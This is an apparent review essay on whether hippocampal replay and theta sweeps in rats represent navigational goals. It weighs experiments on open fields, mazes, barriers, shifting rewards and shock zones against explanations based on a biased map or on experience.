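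Pfeiffer's restrictions also selected moments when a goal signal might be weak. A rat that is close to Home but running at least 30 degrees off course may not be trying to get there. It could be on its way to search for a Random well, since his selection doesn't exclude those periods. On the Honeycomb maze, sweeps matched the goal's direction less closely when the rat was near the goal, perhaps because a nearby target covers a wider range of angles. If the same is true in the open field, Pfeiffer tested for the effect where it should be smallest.

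The analysis by Yu and colleagues has the opposite weakness. On trips to Home, the movement and goal directions often agree, so the conclusion depends on separating their influences statistically. The effect is also small. They scored each sweep by the cosine of the angle between it and a given direction, which is 1 for exact agreement, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. The coefficients they report add up to an average of about 0.16 for the goal and 0.05 for movement on trips to Home, compared with about 0.07 for both during random search. An average of 0.16 is about what would result if one sweep in six pointed exactly at Home and the rest pointed in random directions.

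Such a mixture could reconcile the results. *Goal-directed hippocampal theta sweeps during memory-guided navigation* reports two types of sweep in rats, one that alternates between left and right in a fixed pattern and another that depends on learning. According to The Transmitter's *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate*, rats that had learned the positions of three water sources still produced alternating sweeps while navigating to them. If most sweeps alternate around the direction of movement and a minority point to the goal, the average will depend heavily on which moments an analyst selects.

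Applying both measures to the same cycles, limited to trips to Home and sorted by distance and direction of movement, could settle the disagreement. Sorting them by trial as well would test the proposal that sweeps build the paths that replay follows. If they do, sweeps should point to Home before trial 7, when Home emerges in smooth replay. If they start pointing there only afterwards, or never do, they can't be the cause of Home's emergence in replay.

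### Where a steering signal could come from

Yu and colleagues use a computer model of theta sweeps to show how a goal could steer activity across an even map. One part of the model is a ring of direction cells, each with a preferred compass direction. Cells with similar preferences excite each other, and general inhibition restrains the rest, so the activity forms a single bump on the ring. The other part is a flat sheet of place cells, with a second bump that starts near the rat's position. In each theta cycle, the direction bump pushes the place bump across the sheet, producing a sweep. *Oscillations and Boundaries in My Route Through the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes evidence for a similar circuit in rats exploring open fields. The circuit runs from direction cells to place cells through grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations.

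The new element is an input that depends on the goal. A direction cell that prefers direction ψ receives

A × exp( −|ψ − φ|² / 4γ² )

where φ is the direction from the rat to the goal, A is the strength of the input and γ sets its width. If γ is 30 degrees, a value chosen here for illustration, a cell that prefers the goal's exact direction receives the full input. A cell 60 degrees away receives 37 per cent of it, and one 120 degrees away receives 2 per cent. The direction bump therefore shifts towards the goal, and the sweeps follow. Without this input, the simulated sweeps alternate to the left and right of the direction of movement.

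The model's place fields are evenly spaced, and the connections between its place cells depend only on the distance between their fields. It therefore shows that a direction signal can produce goal-directed sequences without a biased map. It doesn't show that the brain uses such a signal for replay, because Yu and colleagues supplied the goal's direction themselves and simulated only theta sweeps. They explain replay by changes in connections. If they are right, replay should lag behind the sweeps when the goal moves, whereas a signal that steers replay directly could redirect it at once.

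A direction signal also doesn't determine where a path stops. Suppose the goal is 60 cm east of the rat and the replay runs 150 cm to the east. The path points at the goal but ends 90 cm beyond it. The endpoints of many such replays would be scattered along a line through the goal, but Pfeiffer and Foster found a cluster at Home itself. To explain that cluster, the signal would have to include distance or mark the goal's position on the map. Yu and colleagues' measure of replay on the Honeycomb maze was also directional, so it doesn't show that those paths ended at the goal.

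Ormond and O'Keefe found cells that might provide some of the missing information. Of 456 place cells, 142 (31 per cent) fired more when the rat's head was at a particular angle to one point in or around the maze. A cell might have its place field in the north-east corner, for example, and fire most there when the rat faces a point near the goal. Ormond and O'Keefe call these points convergence sinks. To find each cell's sink, they tested a grid of possible points, chose the one for which firing depended most on direction, and checked the result against shuffled data. The sinks were widely scattered, but in four of the five rats they were densest around the goal. The firing of 81 of the cells also carried enough information about distance and direction to locate the sink.

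When the goal moved, the sinks reorganized around the new one. Most of the change came from different cells gaining sinks, but in the 28 cells that had a sink both before and after, 64 per cent of the sinks moved towards the new goal. The same cells' place fields shifted only slightly. An ordinary firing-rate map averages over the directions the rat faces, so it could look unchanged while the cells' directional tuning followed the goal. When the rats foraged with every platform raised, only 13 per cent of cells had sinks, and the sinks no longer clustered around the goal. The tuning therefore seems to depend on what the rat is doing, although the change in the maze might also have contributed.

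Ormond and O'Keefe excluded likely ripples from their data, so they didn't test whether this tuning affects replay. The tuning may also result from steering rather than cause it. In the model by Yu and colleagues, many simulated place cells developed similar tuning around the goal without being programmed to. This tuning arose from the goal input to the direction cells and from fatigue in place cells that had recently fired.

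Yu and colleagues suggest that the goal input could come from the retrosplenial cortex, which represents important locations, or from the medial prefrontal cortex. Whatever its source, the input may be able to change quickly. In *Attention-like regulation of theta sweeps in the brain's spatial navigation circuit*, Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues (2026) found that sweeps tracked a moving target while a rat chased it, without the rat having learned beforehand where the target would be. This shows that a new path doesn't have to become familiar before sweeps can follow it, although a visible target can't explain the sweeps on the Honeycomb maze, where the goal was unmarked.

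The orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in choice, has a signal that identifies the destination itself. In *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021) trained rats on a two-metre track with ten wells. Two wells gave water, but only if the rat alternated between them. The experimenters switched to another pair after at least six correct choices in a row. A decoder could identify the next well from the firing of orbitofrontal neurons about 1.1 seconds before the rat set off. The signal lasted throughout the journey and didn't represent the wells the rat passed on the way.

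This task includes the comparison missing from the open-field experiment, because both wells in a pair provide reward about equally often but only one is the next destination. When the rat was about to visit the wrong well, the decoder identified that well as accurately as it identified the right well on correct trials. The neurons therefore represented the rat's chosen destination and not simply where reward was available.

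Basu and colleagues also interfered with the signal by using light to make orbitofrontal neurons fire in an artificial pattern for six seconds. The rats made more errors on the next journey when the light came on as they set off than when it came on as they began to lick at a well. They had largely recovered by the following trial, so they hadn't forgotten where the water was. This is causal evidence that the region helps determine where the rat goes, although the timing comparison came from nine sessions in three rats. Basu and colleagues didn't record replay in this task, so the result isn't evidence about replay.

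An orbitofrontal signal could select the endpoint of a replay, but Pfeiffer proposes that replay activates the orbitofrontal cortex instead. In his account, a ripple represents the distant goal before the rat moves, which activates the orbitofrontal neurons that maintain a representation of the goal during the journey. If the orbitofrontal cortex selects the endpoint, its neurons should represent a well before a replay ends there, whereas in Pfeiffer's account they should do so afterwards. The signal that Basu and colleagues detected emerged only about a second before departure, too late to guide replays from earlier in the pause unless a weaker version was already present.

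Testing this requires recordings from both regions at once. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) made such recordings in *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity*, while five rats learned two new food locations each day. CA1 cells encoded location more precisely, while activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex changed more as the rats learned the new goals. The two regions' theta rhythms were more synchronized while the rats were travelling than when they were at the goals. But the recordings averaged only about 14 excitatory CA1 cells per session, far fewer than the 80 or more in each of the open-field sessions, and probably too few to show where a replayed path ends.

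## Can replay reach a goal by a path the animal has never taken?

A replayed path that the rat has never taken can't be a copy of an earlier run, but it may still be made of familiar pieces. This may have been true of the paths between new pairs of start and goal in the 2013 open-field experiment. If a rat has walked from A to B and from C to B, but never from A to C, a random walk over learned links can still get from A to C by going to B and then following the C-to-B path backwards.

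It also matters whether the route or the endpoint is new. Suppose a barrier blocks a rat's usual way to water, and replay starts to go around the barrier and stop at the water. The route is new, which shows that the map now includes the barrier, but the endpoint is the same. If the water moves instead, and replay starts to stop at the new site, the endpoint is new. The goal-coding account is a claim about endpoints, so a new route does little to support it without evidence that a goal determined where the route stopped.

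### A shortcut in a figure-eight maze

In *Hippocampal Replay is Not a Simple Function of Experience*, Gupta, van der Meer and colleagues (2010) recorded rats in a figure-eight maze. A rat ran up the central stem, turned left or right at the top and looped back to the start, stopping at feeding stations on the way. In some sessions it had to turn left every time, in others right every time, and in others it had to alternate. Each rat ran two different kinds of session a day.

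Because the laps went one way, no rat ever ran along the top of the maze from the left corner to the right corner, but replay sometimes depicted that journey. *Hippocampal Replay Isn't Just Rehearsal*, a summary from IGERT, the American training programme that funded Gupta, explains that these shortcuts joined part of a left lap in reverse, from the corner back to the top of the stem, to part of a right lap running forwards.

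This rules out the idea that replay only copies whole runs, but sampling would produce the same shortcuts. Suppose a rat has run ten left laps and ten right laps, so it has used the link between the stem and the junction 20 times and the link from the junction to each corner ten times. Suppose also that replay can cross a link in either direction, never turns straight back, and chooses among links in proportion to their use. A replay that reaches the junction from the left corner will then go down the stem two-thirds of the time. The other third of the time, it will take the shortcut to the right corner, even though nothing represents a goal.

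Diekmann and Cheng tested their sampling algorithm on a simplified version of the maze. The simulated animal ran left, right or alternating laps for 20 trials, and the algorithm generated replays after each trial. It produced shortcuts, which they attribute to its random choice of experiences and to differences in how strong those experiences were.

Gupta and colleagues' other finding is harder to explain by familiarity alone. When a rat had turned left throughout its first session and was turning right in its second, it was more likely to replay the left half of the maze, even while it sat at a feeding station on the right. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Gupta was a student, the rats were most likely to replay the path they had experienced less often. The review *Reactivation, Replay, and Preplay* notes that neither the most recent experience nor the total accumulated experience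 accounts for the intervals between experience and replay. Even so, Zhou and colleagues' context model, which has no goal, can account for replay of the opposite arm.

The shortcuts were new routes, but there is no sign that a goal determined where they ended. They ran from one corner to the other, and the experimenters did not move a reward to test whether the endpoints would move too.

### An arm the rats could see but not enter

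Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015), in *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, looked for preplay, which is activity that matches a place the animal has yet to visit. They recorded 212 place cells in four rats, with 37 to 66 cells in each. The track was T-shaped, with a stem 222 cm long and arms spanning 200 cm from tip to tip. A barrier of wooden bars near the top of the stem let the rats see both arms but enter neither.

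Each rat first rested for about an hour in a small enclosure, then ran 20 laps on the stem. Next, the experimenter put food at the end of one arm and stood beside it to attract the rat's interest. After at least ten minutes of this, the rat rested for about another hour. The experimenter then removed the barrier, and the rat ran 20 laps on each arm. The food cue was gone by then, but all four rats turned towards the cued arm first.

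Ólafsdóttir and colleagues could map the cells' place fields on the arms only from these last runs. They used the fields to work out the order in which the cells fired along each arm, then checked whether bursts of spikes during the earlier rest periods had followed the same order. They counted a burst as preplay if its order correlated significantly with the order on the arm, forwards or backwards. To find out how many bursts would pass by chance, they swapped the cells' identities.

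| Rest period | Arm | Bursts | Preplay events | Share | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rats saw the track | Cued | 1,307 | 62 | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Before the rats saw the track | Uncued | 1,670 | 72 | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| After they saw the food | Cued | 1,628 | 120 | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| After they saw the food | Uncued | 1,657 | 73 | 4.4% | 4.2% |

Preplay exceeded chance only for the cued arm, and only after the rats had seen the food (p < 0.001). The effect is small. Chance alone would produce about 79 of the 120 events, so the excess is about 41 events across four rats.

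An uneven map doesn't readily explain the difference, which remained when Ólafsdóttir and colleagues used equal numbers of cells for the two arms and when they matched how active the cells were during rest. Place fields were also about equally stable on both arms.

Copying can't explain preplay of the cued arm, because no rat had been there. Familiar approaches can't explain it either, at least in the form that works for the open field, because that form depends on links the rats had already walked. If replay was sampling a map, that map must have come from looking at the arm or from connections that already existed.

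### What the reviewers doubted

The journal eLife first rejected the paper and accepted it only after an appeal and further revision. It published the reviewers' objections and the replies from Ólafsdóttir and colleagues.

The reviewers thought that data from only two of the four rats firmly supported the conclusion. One rat contributed only nine preplay events from 44 bursts, and another had a p-value of 0.38 in the table. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues replied that 0.38 was a typing error for 0.038, and that earlier replay studies had used similar numbers of events per animal. Leaving out the rat with nine events lowers the pooled share only from 7.4 to 7.0 per cent, so the result doesn't depend on that rat.

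The reviewers also worried about false positives. The method used only the first spike from each cell, and two rats had shown apparently significant preplay of an arm before they had seen the track. At the reviewers' insistence, Ólafsdóttir and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian decoder in the three rats with the most cells. After the food cue, 7.6 per cent of bursts matched the cued arm and 4.8 per cent matched the uncued one. With the decoder, no rat showed significant preplay in the first rest period. The reanalysis largely answers the objection to the method, but it used the same recordings, so it doesn't show that the effect would appear in other rats.

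Another objection concerns whether the events were directed at the food. The reviewers considered "desired paths" an overstatement in the paper's original title, "The Hippocampus Constructs Desired Paths through Unexplored Space". They would have expected more forward than reverse events if the hippocampus had been constructing a route to the food, but the numbers were similar (6.9 per cent of bursts were forward and 7.8 per cent reverse, p = 0.18). Preplay also matched runs towards the end of the arm about as often as runs back from it (7.3 and 7.4 per cent).

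In reply, Ólafsdóttir and colleagues changed the title and stopped describing the events as planning. They suggested that forward preplay might simulate a path to the food and reverse preplay might evaluate it, as some theories of learning propose. That is possible, but then the direction of the events is no longer evidence for a goal. The analysis also left out the last 20 cm of each arm, because rats eat and groom there, so it couldn't show whether any event reached the place where the food had been. Along the rest of the cued arm, preplay was not significantly concentrated in any section.

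The reviewers' remaining major objection was that other researchers had found preplay of tracks that rats had never seen. Those researchers proposed that the hippocampus already contains firing sequences, which later become attached to new places. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues found no significant preplay of the stem before the rats saw it, although one measure came close (p = 0.053). They suggested that their more complicated track had weakened the effect.

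Ready-made sequences would change what the main result means. Suppose four cells tend to fire in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 during rest, before any of them has a place field on the track. If the rat's interest in the cued arm leads those cells to form fields there in the same order, an experimenter will later classify the resting bursts as preplay of that arm. The bursts would match the arm because its map developed from them, even if they didn't represent a route to food at the time. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues say they can't tell whether the bias came from an active simulation of paths or from existing groups of cells forming fields on the cued arm in this way.

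The timing suggests that the bias began while the rats were watching the food. Before the cue, cells that would later fire on the cued arm and cells that would later fire on the uncued arm were about equally active in bursts. In the first five minutes after the cue, the cued-arm cells were 1.78 times as active as the others. The ratio fell to 1.30 in the first half of the following rest and 1.10 in the second. Sequences recorded during the cueing period add little evidence, because Ólafsdóttir and colleagues found only 11 preplay events for the cued arm and seven for the uncued one. They describe that difference as just short of significance (p = 0.052), but a standard comparison of the two proportions gives p ≈ 0.35.

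Food clearly affected the rats' behaviour as well as their preplay. During the cueing period, they spent about two-thirds of their time on the cued side of the stem and looked towards the cued arm more than the other. Ranking the four rats by their interest in the cued arm gave the same order as ranking them by how much they preplayed it, although with so few animals this isn't significant (p = 0.083). Motivation may therefore have acted through attention. A rat that looks longer at one arm learns more about it, and the experimenter standing there gave it something to look at besides the food. A useful control would put something equally interesting but inedible at the end of one arm. If the rats preplayed that arm as much, the effect wouldn't require a represented food goal.

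### Barriers that moved every session

Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, added barriers to a smaller version of the Home-well task, using a 90 cm square arena with nine wells. Before nearly every session, they chose a new Home well and placed six see-through barriers in a new combination of the 12 available slots, which allows 924 arrangements. Some rats had experienced dozens of earlier layouts, so their old habits often conflicted with the current layout.

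The analysis covered replay in three rats over 37 sessions, 31 of which had barriers. To measure how well replay fitted the barrier layout, it divided each replayed path into short steps. A step scored high if it ran parallel to a nearby barrier and low if it headed straight at one. The analysis also scored the same replays against the 923 layouts that weren't in place. In 27 of the 31 sessions, the average score for the real layout was higher than at least 95 per cent of the scores for the others. Chance would produce one or two such sessions.

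Replay adapted to the barriers early in each session, and the effect extended almost 18 cm from them. It didn't depend on which way the rat was facing, so seeing the barriers probably doesn't explain it. Widloski and Foster found a similar effect when they included bursts that hadn't qualified as replay. Activity took longer to pass between two places on opposite sides of a barrier than between places with nothing in the way.

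Most of the map stayed the same between neighbouring sessions. Place fields were stable in 58 per cent of cells, and the combined activity of the cells was stable at 87 per cent of locations. Some of the remaining cells seemed to respond to the barriers, but the barrier effect remained when Widloski and Foster used only stable cells. This is strong evidence that replay can change without a wholesale change in place fields.

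The links between cells could change instead. *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* points out that many earlier models of replay set the strength of each link by the straight-line distance between the two cells' fields. Replay in these models passes through thin walls. If link strength halves with every 10 cm, and two places lie 10 cm apart across a barrier but 60 cm apart on foot, the link between them has a strength of 1/2 by straight-line distance and 1/64 by walking distance. Replay that follows links based on walking distance will seldom cross the barrier, wherever it is going.

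Widloski and Foster simulated a network whose links combined the old layout with the new one. Most of its replays did not cross the new barrier, but a few did, as did some of the rats' replays. Remnants of old learning could therefore explain these crossings. Replay can also follow routes that are currently closed. *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus* reports replay of a detour after the detour sessions had ended, even when the animal could no longer reach that part of the maze.

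Replays that go around a new barrier show that replay uses an updated map, but not that it represents a goal, because a random walk over the same updated links would also go around the barrier. The barrier score also covers all the replays in a session, including any that followed detours the rat had already run, so it doesn't specifically test entirely new paths.

Home also moved between sessions, so the experiment did change the endpoint. Replays that began while the rat was drinking at a Random well ended at the current Home well more often than at other wells. Place fields were stable, so extra place cells are an unlikely cause. But Home was again both the goal and the most rewarded well of the session, and the barrier result makes an explanation based on connections more plausible. If connections can change fast enough within a session to steer replay around a new barrier, they may also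 change fast enough to draw it to a new Home.

### A better route before the rats adopted it

Igata, Ikegaya and Sasaki (2020), in *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning*, moved a reward during a recording and tracked replay as five rats worked out a new route. The rats first ran from a start area to a checkpoint, C1, for 20 microlitres of chocolate milk, and then to a goal area for 200 microlitres. After 11 to 14 trials, the experimenters moved the smaller reward to a second checkpoint, C2, and the rats had to visit C2 before they could get the larger one.

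At first, the rats kept running to C1 and on towards the goal area before going to C2. They took 26 trials on average to settle on the efficient route, which ran from the start to C2 and then to the goal. Igata and colleagues recorded 355 neurons, decoded 2,586 bursts, and assigned each burst to the section of the route it represented most strongly.

Early in learning, most bursts represented the paths between the goal area and C2, which the rats were then using. In the last third of the learning phase, bursts most often represented the path from the start to C2, although the rats had not yet settled on it. This path's share of bursts began to rise an average of 16.4 trials before the rats reached the learning point. The standard deviation across the five rats was 19.5 trials, so the average is less than two standard errors from zero.

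Igata and colleagues say in their summary that the rats had "never exploited" this path, but they also report a few runs along it during that last third of learning. The result therefore counts against the idea that replay is proportional to how often a rat has run a path. It doesn't rule out a sampler that learns quickly from a few runs, or one that joins pieces of other routes across the open field.

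The rats also already knew that C2 provided milk, because they had been reaching it from the goal area. Late in learning, the route to C2 changed but the reward site did not. The earlier shift, from paths involving C1 to paths involving C2, did follow a change of reward site. Reward size alone does not explain which paths the bursts represented, because they represented the paths leading to C2, from the start and from the goal area, more often than the path from C2 to the much larger reward.

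Assigning a burst to a path doesn't show where the replay ended, because a reverse replay of the path from the start to C2 ends at the start. Only 28 per cent of the bursts had a clear direction, and slightly more of those ran in reverse (390) than forwards (345). In the open part of the maze, reverse replay became more common as learning progressed. The growing share of bursts assigned to the new path therefore doesn't measure how many replays ended at the new reward.

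Nearly half the place cells (116 of 237) also had fields that recurred at the same stage of the task, for example on the way to whichever checkpoint held the milk. Like the reward cells, these cells can make part of the map follow a reward when it moves. The decoder still located running rats accurately with these cells included, but a burst of about a tenth of a second provides much less information than a run.

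In other rats, Igata and colleagues used electrical pulses to interrupt ripples after the reward had moved. These rats switched routes more often after first finding the efficient path, whereas rats that received delayed pulses did not. If replay had been constructing the new route, the interruption should have delayed the rats' first use of it, but there was no significant delay in either first using the path or reaching the learning point. Replay seems to have helped the rats stick to the new route, but this experiment gives no evidence that they needed replay to find it.

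## What is replayed when the current goal differs from past rewards?

When an experimenter moves a reward, replay often shifts to the new site, but this does not separate the accounts because the animal both wants to go there and is now rewarded there. The accounts can be separated when the animal wants to go somewhere other than where it has received the most reward, spent the most time, or just been. Replayed paths should then end at the wanted place if a goal determines the endpoint, at the most rewarded place if past rewards have biased the map, and where the animal has recently been going if replay copies recent behaviour.

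### Hungry days and thirsty days

One way to test these predictions is to change what the rat wants while keeping the maze the same. Four rats ran on a T-maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. The experimenters restricted food before one day's session and water before the next, then let the rats choose between the arms. Hungry rats mostly went left and thirsty rats mostly went right, but their ripples replayed the food arm less on hungry days than on thirsty days.

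The main analysis treated each ripple as one time window and estimated the odds that its spikes represented a left trip rather than a right one. More place cells or faster-firing cells on one arm could bias these odds toward that arm. The experimenters therefore compared each ripple's odds with 1,000 values calculated after shuffling the cells' left and right firing maps.

The stem of the maze posed another problem, because some place cells there fire differently depending on which way the rat is about to turn. Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues (2026) call these splitter cells in *The hippocampus as a generative model*. Because of them, a decoder can label a replay as "left" even if the replay never leaves the stem. When the experimenters excluded the stem, the shift in replay remained (p = 0.002). Across the 19 sessions, the more a rat favoured an arm, the less its ripples represented that arm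 (r = −0.88).

The shift was already present while the rats rested before each session. What the rats wanted changed between consecutive sessions 15 times, and in 13 of those cases replay during this rest changed in the opposite direction from their choices. If the direction were a coin toss each time, at least 13 of the 15 would do this about once in 270 experiments. The true odds are less extreme because neighbouring comparisons share a session and so aren't independent.

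This is strong evidence against simple goal coding. On hungry days the rats' goal was the food arm, judging by their choices, yet replay shifted towards the water arm, even in the pauses between trials. The shift is also evidence against the idea that replay repeats what the rat has just done, because it appeared before the rats had run that day, and a session spent mostly on the other arm didn't reverse it.

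Replay could still be copying the previous day's runs. Because hungry and thirsty days alternated, the arm a rat wanted less today was usually the one it had run more yesterday. If replay copied those runs, its bias should be stronger after a day on which a rat chose one arm 95 per cent of the time than after a day on which it chose that arm 63 per cent of the time. The experimenters found no such relationship. They found that sessions preceded by a stronger replay bias also showed a stronger preference for one arm, as expected if hunger or thirst affected both. With so few sessions, however, they could have missed a weak influence from the previous day.

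A fixed bias in the map can't explain a shift that reverses every day. The decoder identified trips to the water arm more accurately than trips to the food arm (92 versus 83 per cent after the choice point), but its accuracy didn't differ between hungry and thirsty days. The rats' motivation therefore seems to influence replay, as the goal-coding account predicts, but in the wrong direction.

The experiment establishes a shift in which side of the maze the ripples represented, but it gives much weaker evidence about where paths ended. A separate analysis found 3,780 replayed sequences, more than half of them from one rat. All four rats showed the shift, but it wasn't significant for forward sequences alone (p = 0.10), reverse sequences alone (p = 0.15) or the parts of sequences beyond the choice point (p = 0.29).

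### Goals that moved several times a session

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice*, kept the rats' motivation constant and moved the goal. Their maze was about a metre across and had eight arms leading out of a central box. On each trial, a rat collected a little milk at a home port and then put its nose into whichever of two central ports lit up. It waited there for an unpredictable 2 to 20 seconds, received a little more milk, and chose an arm. Only one arm, the goal, gave a reward, three times as large as each one in the box.

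The rat had to search for the goal arm and then keep returning to it. After 4 to 15 rewards, the goal moved without warning and the rat had to search again. The experimenters chose each new goal at random from the arms that hadn't yet been the goal in that session, so an arm could become the goal again only after all eight had been goals, which rarely happened. The four rats had trained for about three weeks before surgery and had received reward in every arm.

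This design separates places that coincide in most tasks. During a search, the arm the rat last visited, the arm it will visit next and the previous goal can be three different arms. Once the rat has found the new goal, the last and next arms are usually both the current goal, but the previous goal is still a different arm.

Gillespie and colleagues used state-space decoding, which estimates position from the latest spikes and from where the activity was a moment earlier. In simplified form, the calculation is

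P(xₜ, mₜ) ∝ P(spikesₜ | xₜ) × Σ P(xₜ, mₜ | xₜ₋₁, mₜ₋₁) P(xₜ₋₁, mₜ₋₁)

where *x* is position, *t* is the time window and *m* is the type of movement, which can be smooth or can jump between distant places. The sum runs over every earlier position and type of movement. Because the decoder carries information forward, it can use windows of only 2 milliseconds. It also uses the size of each recorded spike directly, so the experimenters didn't have to sort the spikes into separate cells first.

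The earlier toy case with two places, A and B, shows the effect of carrying information forward. One cell prefers A, firing 20 spikes per second there and 2 at B, and the other prefers B, firing 10 spikes per second there and 4 at A. Suppose movement is always smooth and, in one 2-millisecond window, the cell that prefers B fires once while the other is silent. On its own, this window gives B a probability of 72 per cent. But if the decoder gave A a probability of 90 per cent in the window before, and assumes a 95 per cent chance of staying put, A still has a probability of 71 per cent. An identical window straight afterwards raises B to 54 per cent.

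A decoder like this could make activity look smooth when it isn't. To check, Gillespie and colleagues decoded the ripples again, treating each 20-millisecond window independently. This method assigned more than 90 per cent of ripples to the same part of the maze as before, and the main results didn't change.

They then counted "remote" replays, in which most of the decoded probability lay in a different part of the maze from the rat. These made up 35 to 47 per cent of ripples, depending on the rat. Most of the analysis concerned remote replays that occurred while the rat was in the box, before it chose an arm.

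### Old goals outlasted the rats' interest in them

During searches, the previous goal arm accounted for about 20 per cent of these remote replays, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected from an equal split among eight arms. The arm the rat was about to choose was replayed slightly more often than chance in two of the four rats, and the arm it had just visited was replayed less often than chance in all four.

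To separate the influences, Gillespie and colleagues fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts. The model multiplies each rat's baseline replay rate by one factor if an arm is the previous goal, another if it is the last arm visited, and so on. Being the previous goal roughly doubled the rate.

| Arm | Does the rat want to go there? | Effect on replay before the choice |
|---|---|---|
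| Previous goal | No, after the first few trials | About twice the baseline |
| Current goal, fewer than five rewards so far | Yes | No consistent increase |
| Current goal, five or more rewards so far | Yes | Increased in all four rats |
| Next arm, during a search | Yes, on that trial | Small increase, significant in three rats |
| Last arm visited | Depends on the phase | Reduced in all four rats |

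The timing of replay is hard to reconcile with simple goal coding. After the goal moved, visits to the old arm fell to the usual level within a few trials, but replay of that arm peaked several trials after the reward had stopped and remained elevated through at least two more complete rounds of searching and returning. Replay of the new goal grew with the number of rewards received there, although the number of rewards explained only 1 to 3 per cent of the variation from trial to trial.

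A slowly changing map biased by reward would produce much of this pattern. When the goal changes, the old one has been rewarded many times and the new one has not, so replay should lag behind the rat's choices. Gillespie and colleagues checked whether moving the reward had disrupted the map. The decoder located running rats on the goal arm equally well throughout, which showed no sign of a large change. However, this test does not count place fields, and it reveals little about the connections between cells.

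Time since the last visit also influences replay. Among arms that hadn't been the goal in that session, rats replayed an arm more often if they hadn't visited it for more than five trials than if they had visited it one or two trials earlier. A sampler that favours freshly used connections would do the opposite. Any biased-sampling account of these data therefore needs something that temporarily suppresses recently visited places. This could work like the inhibition in Diekmann and Cheng's algorithm, but it would have to last for whole trials instead of a few steps of replay.

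This suppression could also hide a goal signal. Suppose an arm is replayed twice as often when it is the current goal and half as often when the rat has just visited it. During a run of correct trials, the goal arm is also the last arm visited, so the two effects cancel and the arm is replayed at its baseline rate. The regression can separate the effects only by using trials where the two arms differ, which occur mostly around errors. The weak replay of the current goal is therefore weaker evidence against the goal-coding account than it first appears. The strong replay of the previous goal is a bigger problem, because the account doesn't explain why a place the rat no longer wants should be replayed more than any other.

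The rats' errors provide another test. Sometimes a rat that had already found the goal went elsewhere. If it did so because it had a different goal or none, replay of the correct arm should have been weaker before the error. Three rats showed no consistent difference, and in the fourth, replay of the current goal was higher before errors. A model using the number of replays of each kind of arm distinguished correct trials from errors little or no better than chance. Replay of the previous goal also didn't predict whether the rat would go back there or stay away.

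Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay preserves memories of important or neglected places instead of guiding the next choice. They argue that this also explains the T-maze result, because the less-wanted arm had been reliably rewarded and the rats hadn't visited it lately. This explanation fits replay late in a session but not replay during the rest period before the session. When a rat began the day hungry, the neglected arm was the food arm, because the rat had mostly gone for water the day before. A bias towards neglected places would have increased replay of the food arm, but replay had already shifted towards the water arm.

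### Paths into danger

A replayed path can also end somewhere the animal is avoiding. Wu, Haggerty and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal awake replay in fear memory retrieval*, gave rats mild foot-shocks in a zone at one end of a track and later put them back on it. The rats approached the shock zone, stopped, and turned back before entering. According to Pfeiffer, replays during these pauses reliably ran into the shock zone just before the rat turned away.

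The shock zone clearly wasn't a goal in the sense of a place the rat was trying to reach. One could widen the goal-coding account to cover any place that matters for the next action, including places to avoid. Pfeiffer similarly suggests that replay retrieves what lies ahead and may help other brain regions, such as the amygdala, recall that it was unpleasant. But the wider account is much less able to predict where replay will end, because almost any endpoint fits if replay of a chosen place counts as planning to approach it and replay of a rejected place counts as planning to avoid it.

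Experience alone might also explain these paths, as it did in Diekmann and Cheng's shock simulation, which was based on this experiment. The rats had explored the whole track over three earlier phases and had strongly preferred the dark half, where the shocks later came. Diekmann and Cheng did not try to reproduce the exact location or amount of replay. The track also limits the possible paths, because a replay that starts at the rat's position can only run towards the shock zone or away from it.

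In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (Ormond, Serka and Johansen, 2023), four rats chose among three arms that led to the same large food reward. After a baseline period, the rats received eyelid shocks in two of the arms. The safe arm was the one each rat had liked least beforehand, and the rats learned to take it almost without error. This design separates the wanted route from the unwanted ones while keeping the reward site the same.

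Ormond and colleagues found 98 replays after they introduced the shocks. These replays did not significantly favour the safe arm over the shock arms (p = 0.72), the arm the rat took next (p = 0.82), or the arm it had just taken (p = 0.18). Forward and reverse replays were about equally common. Most replays occurred at the main reward site, where the rats had to wait ten seconds between trials. Very few occurred at the choice point, where a rat might be expected to consider its options.

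There were a few suggestive exceptions. One rat twice replayed a path up a shock arm and then chose the safe arm. In another rat, two pairs of replays each showed a shock arm first and the safe arm second, but these occurred on trials when the experimenters had left only one arm open.

The sample is too small to exclude a moderate bias. If 74 of the 98 replays depicted a choice arm, the number expected by chance, the share for the safe arm could be between about 23 and 44 per cent without differing significantly from a third. A preference as strong as the one for the previous goal in the eight-arm maze might be barely detectable, but a weaker one would not be. Ormond and colleagues say that they can't rule out planning. They add that the planning hypothesis makes no clear prediction for their task, because earlier studies reported replay both of paths that rats later took and of paths that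 they avoided.

### Do the tasks explain the conflict with the open field?

Gillespie and colleagues' results conflict most directly with those of Pfeiffer and Foster, who found that replay favoured the Home well, but less so when the rat then went elsewhere. The two tasks differ in several ways that might explain the conflict.

| | Open field | Eight-arm maze |
|---|---|---|
| How often the goal moved | Once a day | Several times a session |
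| Rewards at one goal | 20 by the end of the nineteenth trial | 4 to 15 |
| Earlier goals in the same session | None | One or more, after the first move |
| Where the rat was during the replays | Anywhere except Home | Mostly in the box, before the choice |
| Which events counted | Bursts that formed a smooth path of at least 40 cm | Ripples mainly representing another part of the maze |
| What the experimenters measured | Where the path ended, and its match to the next route | Which arm it mainly represented |

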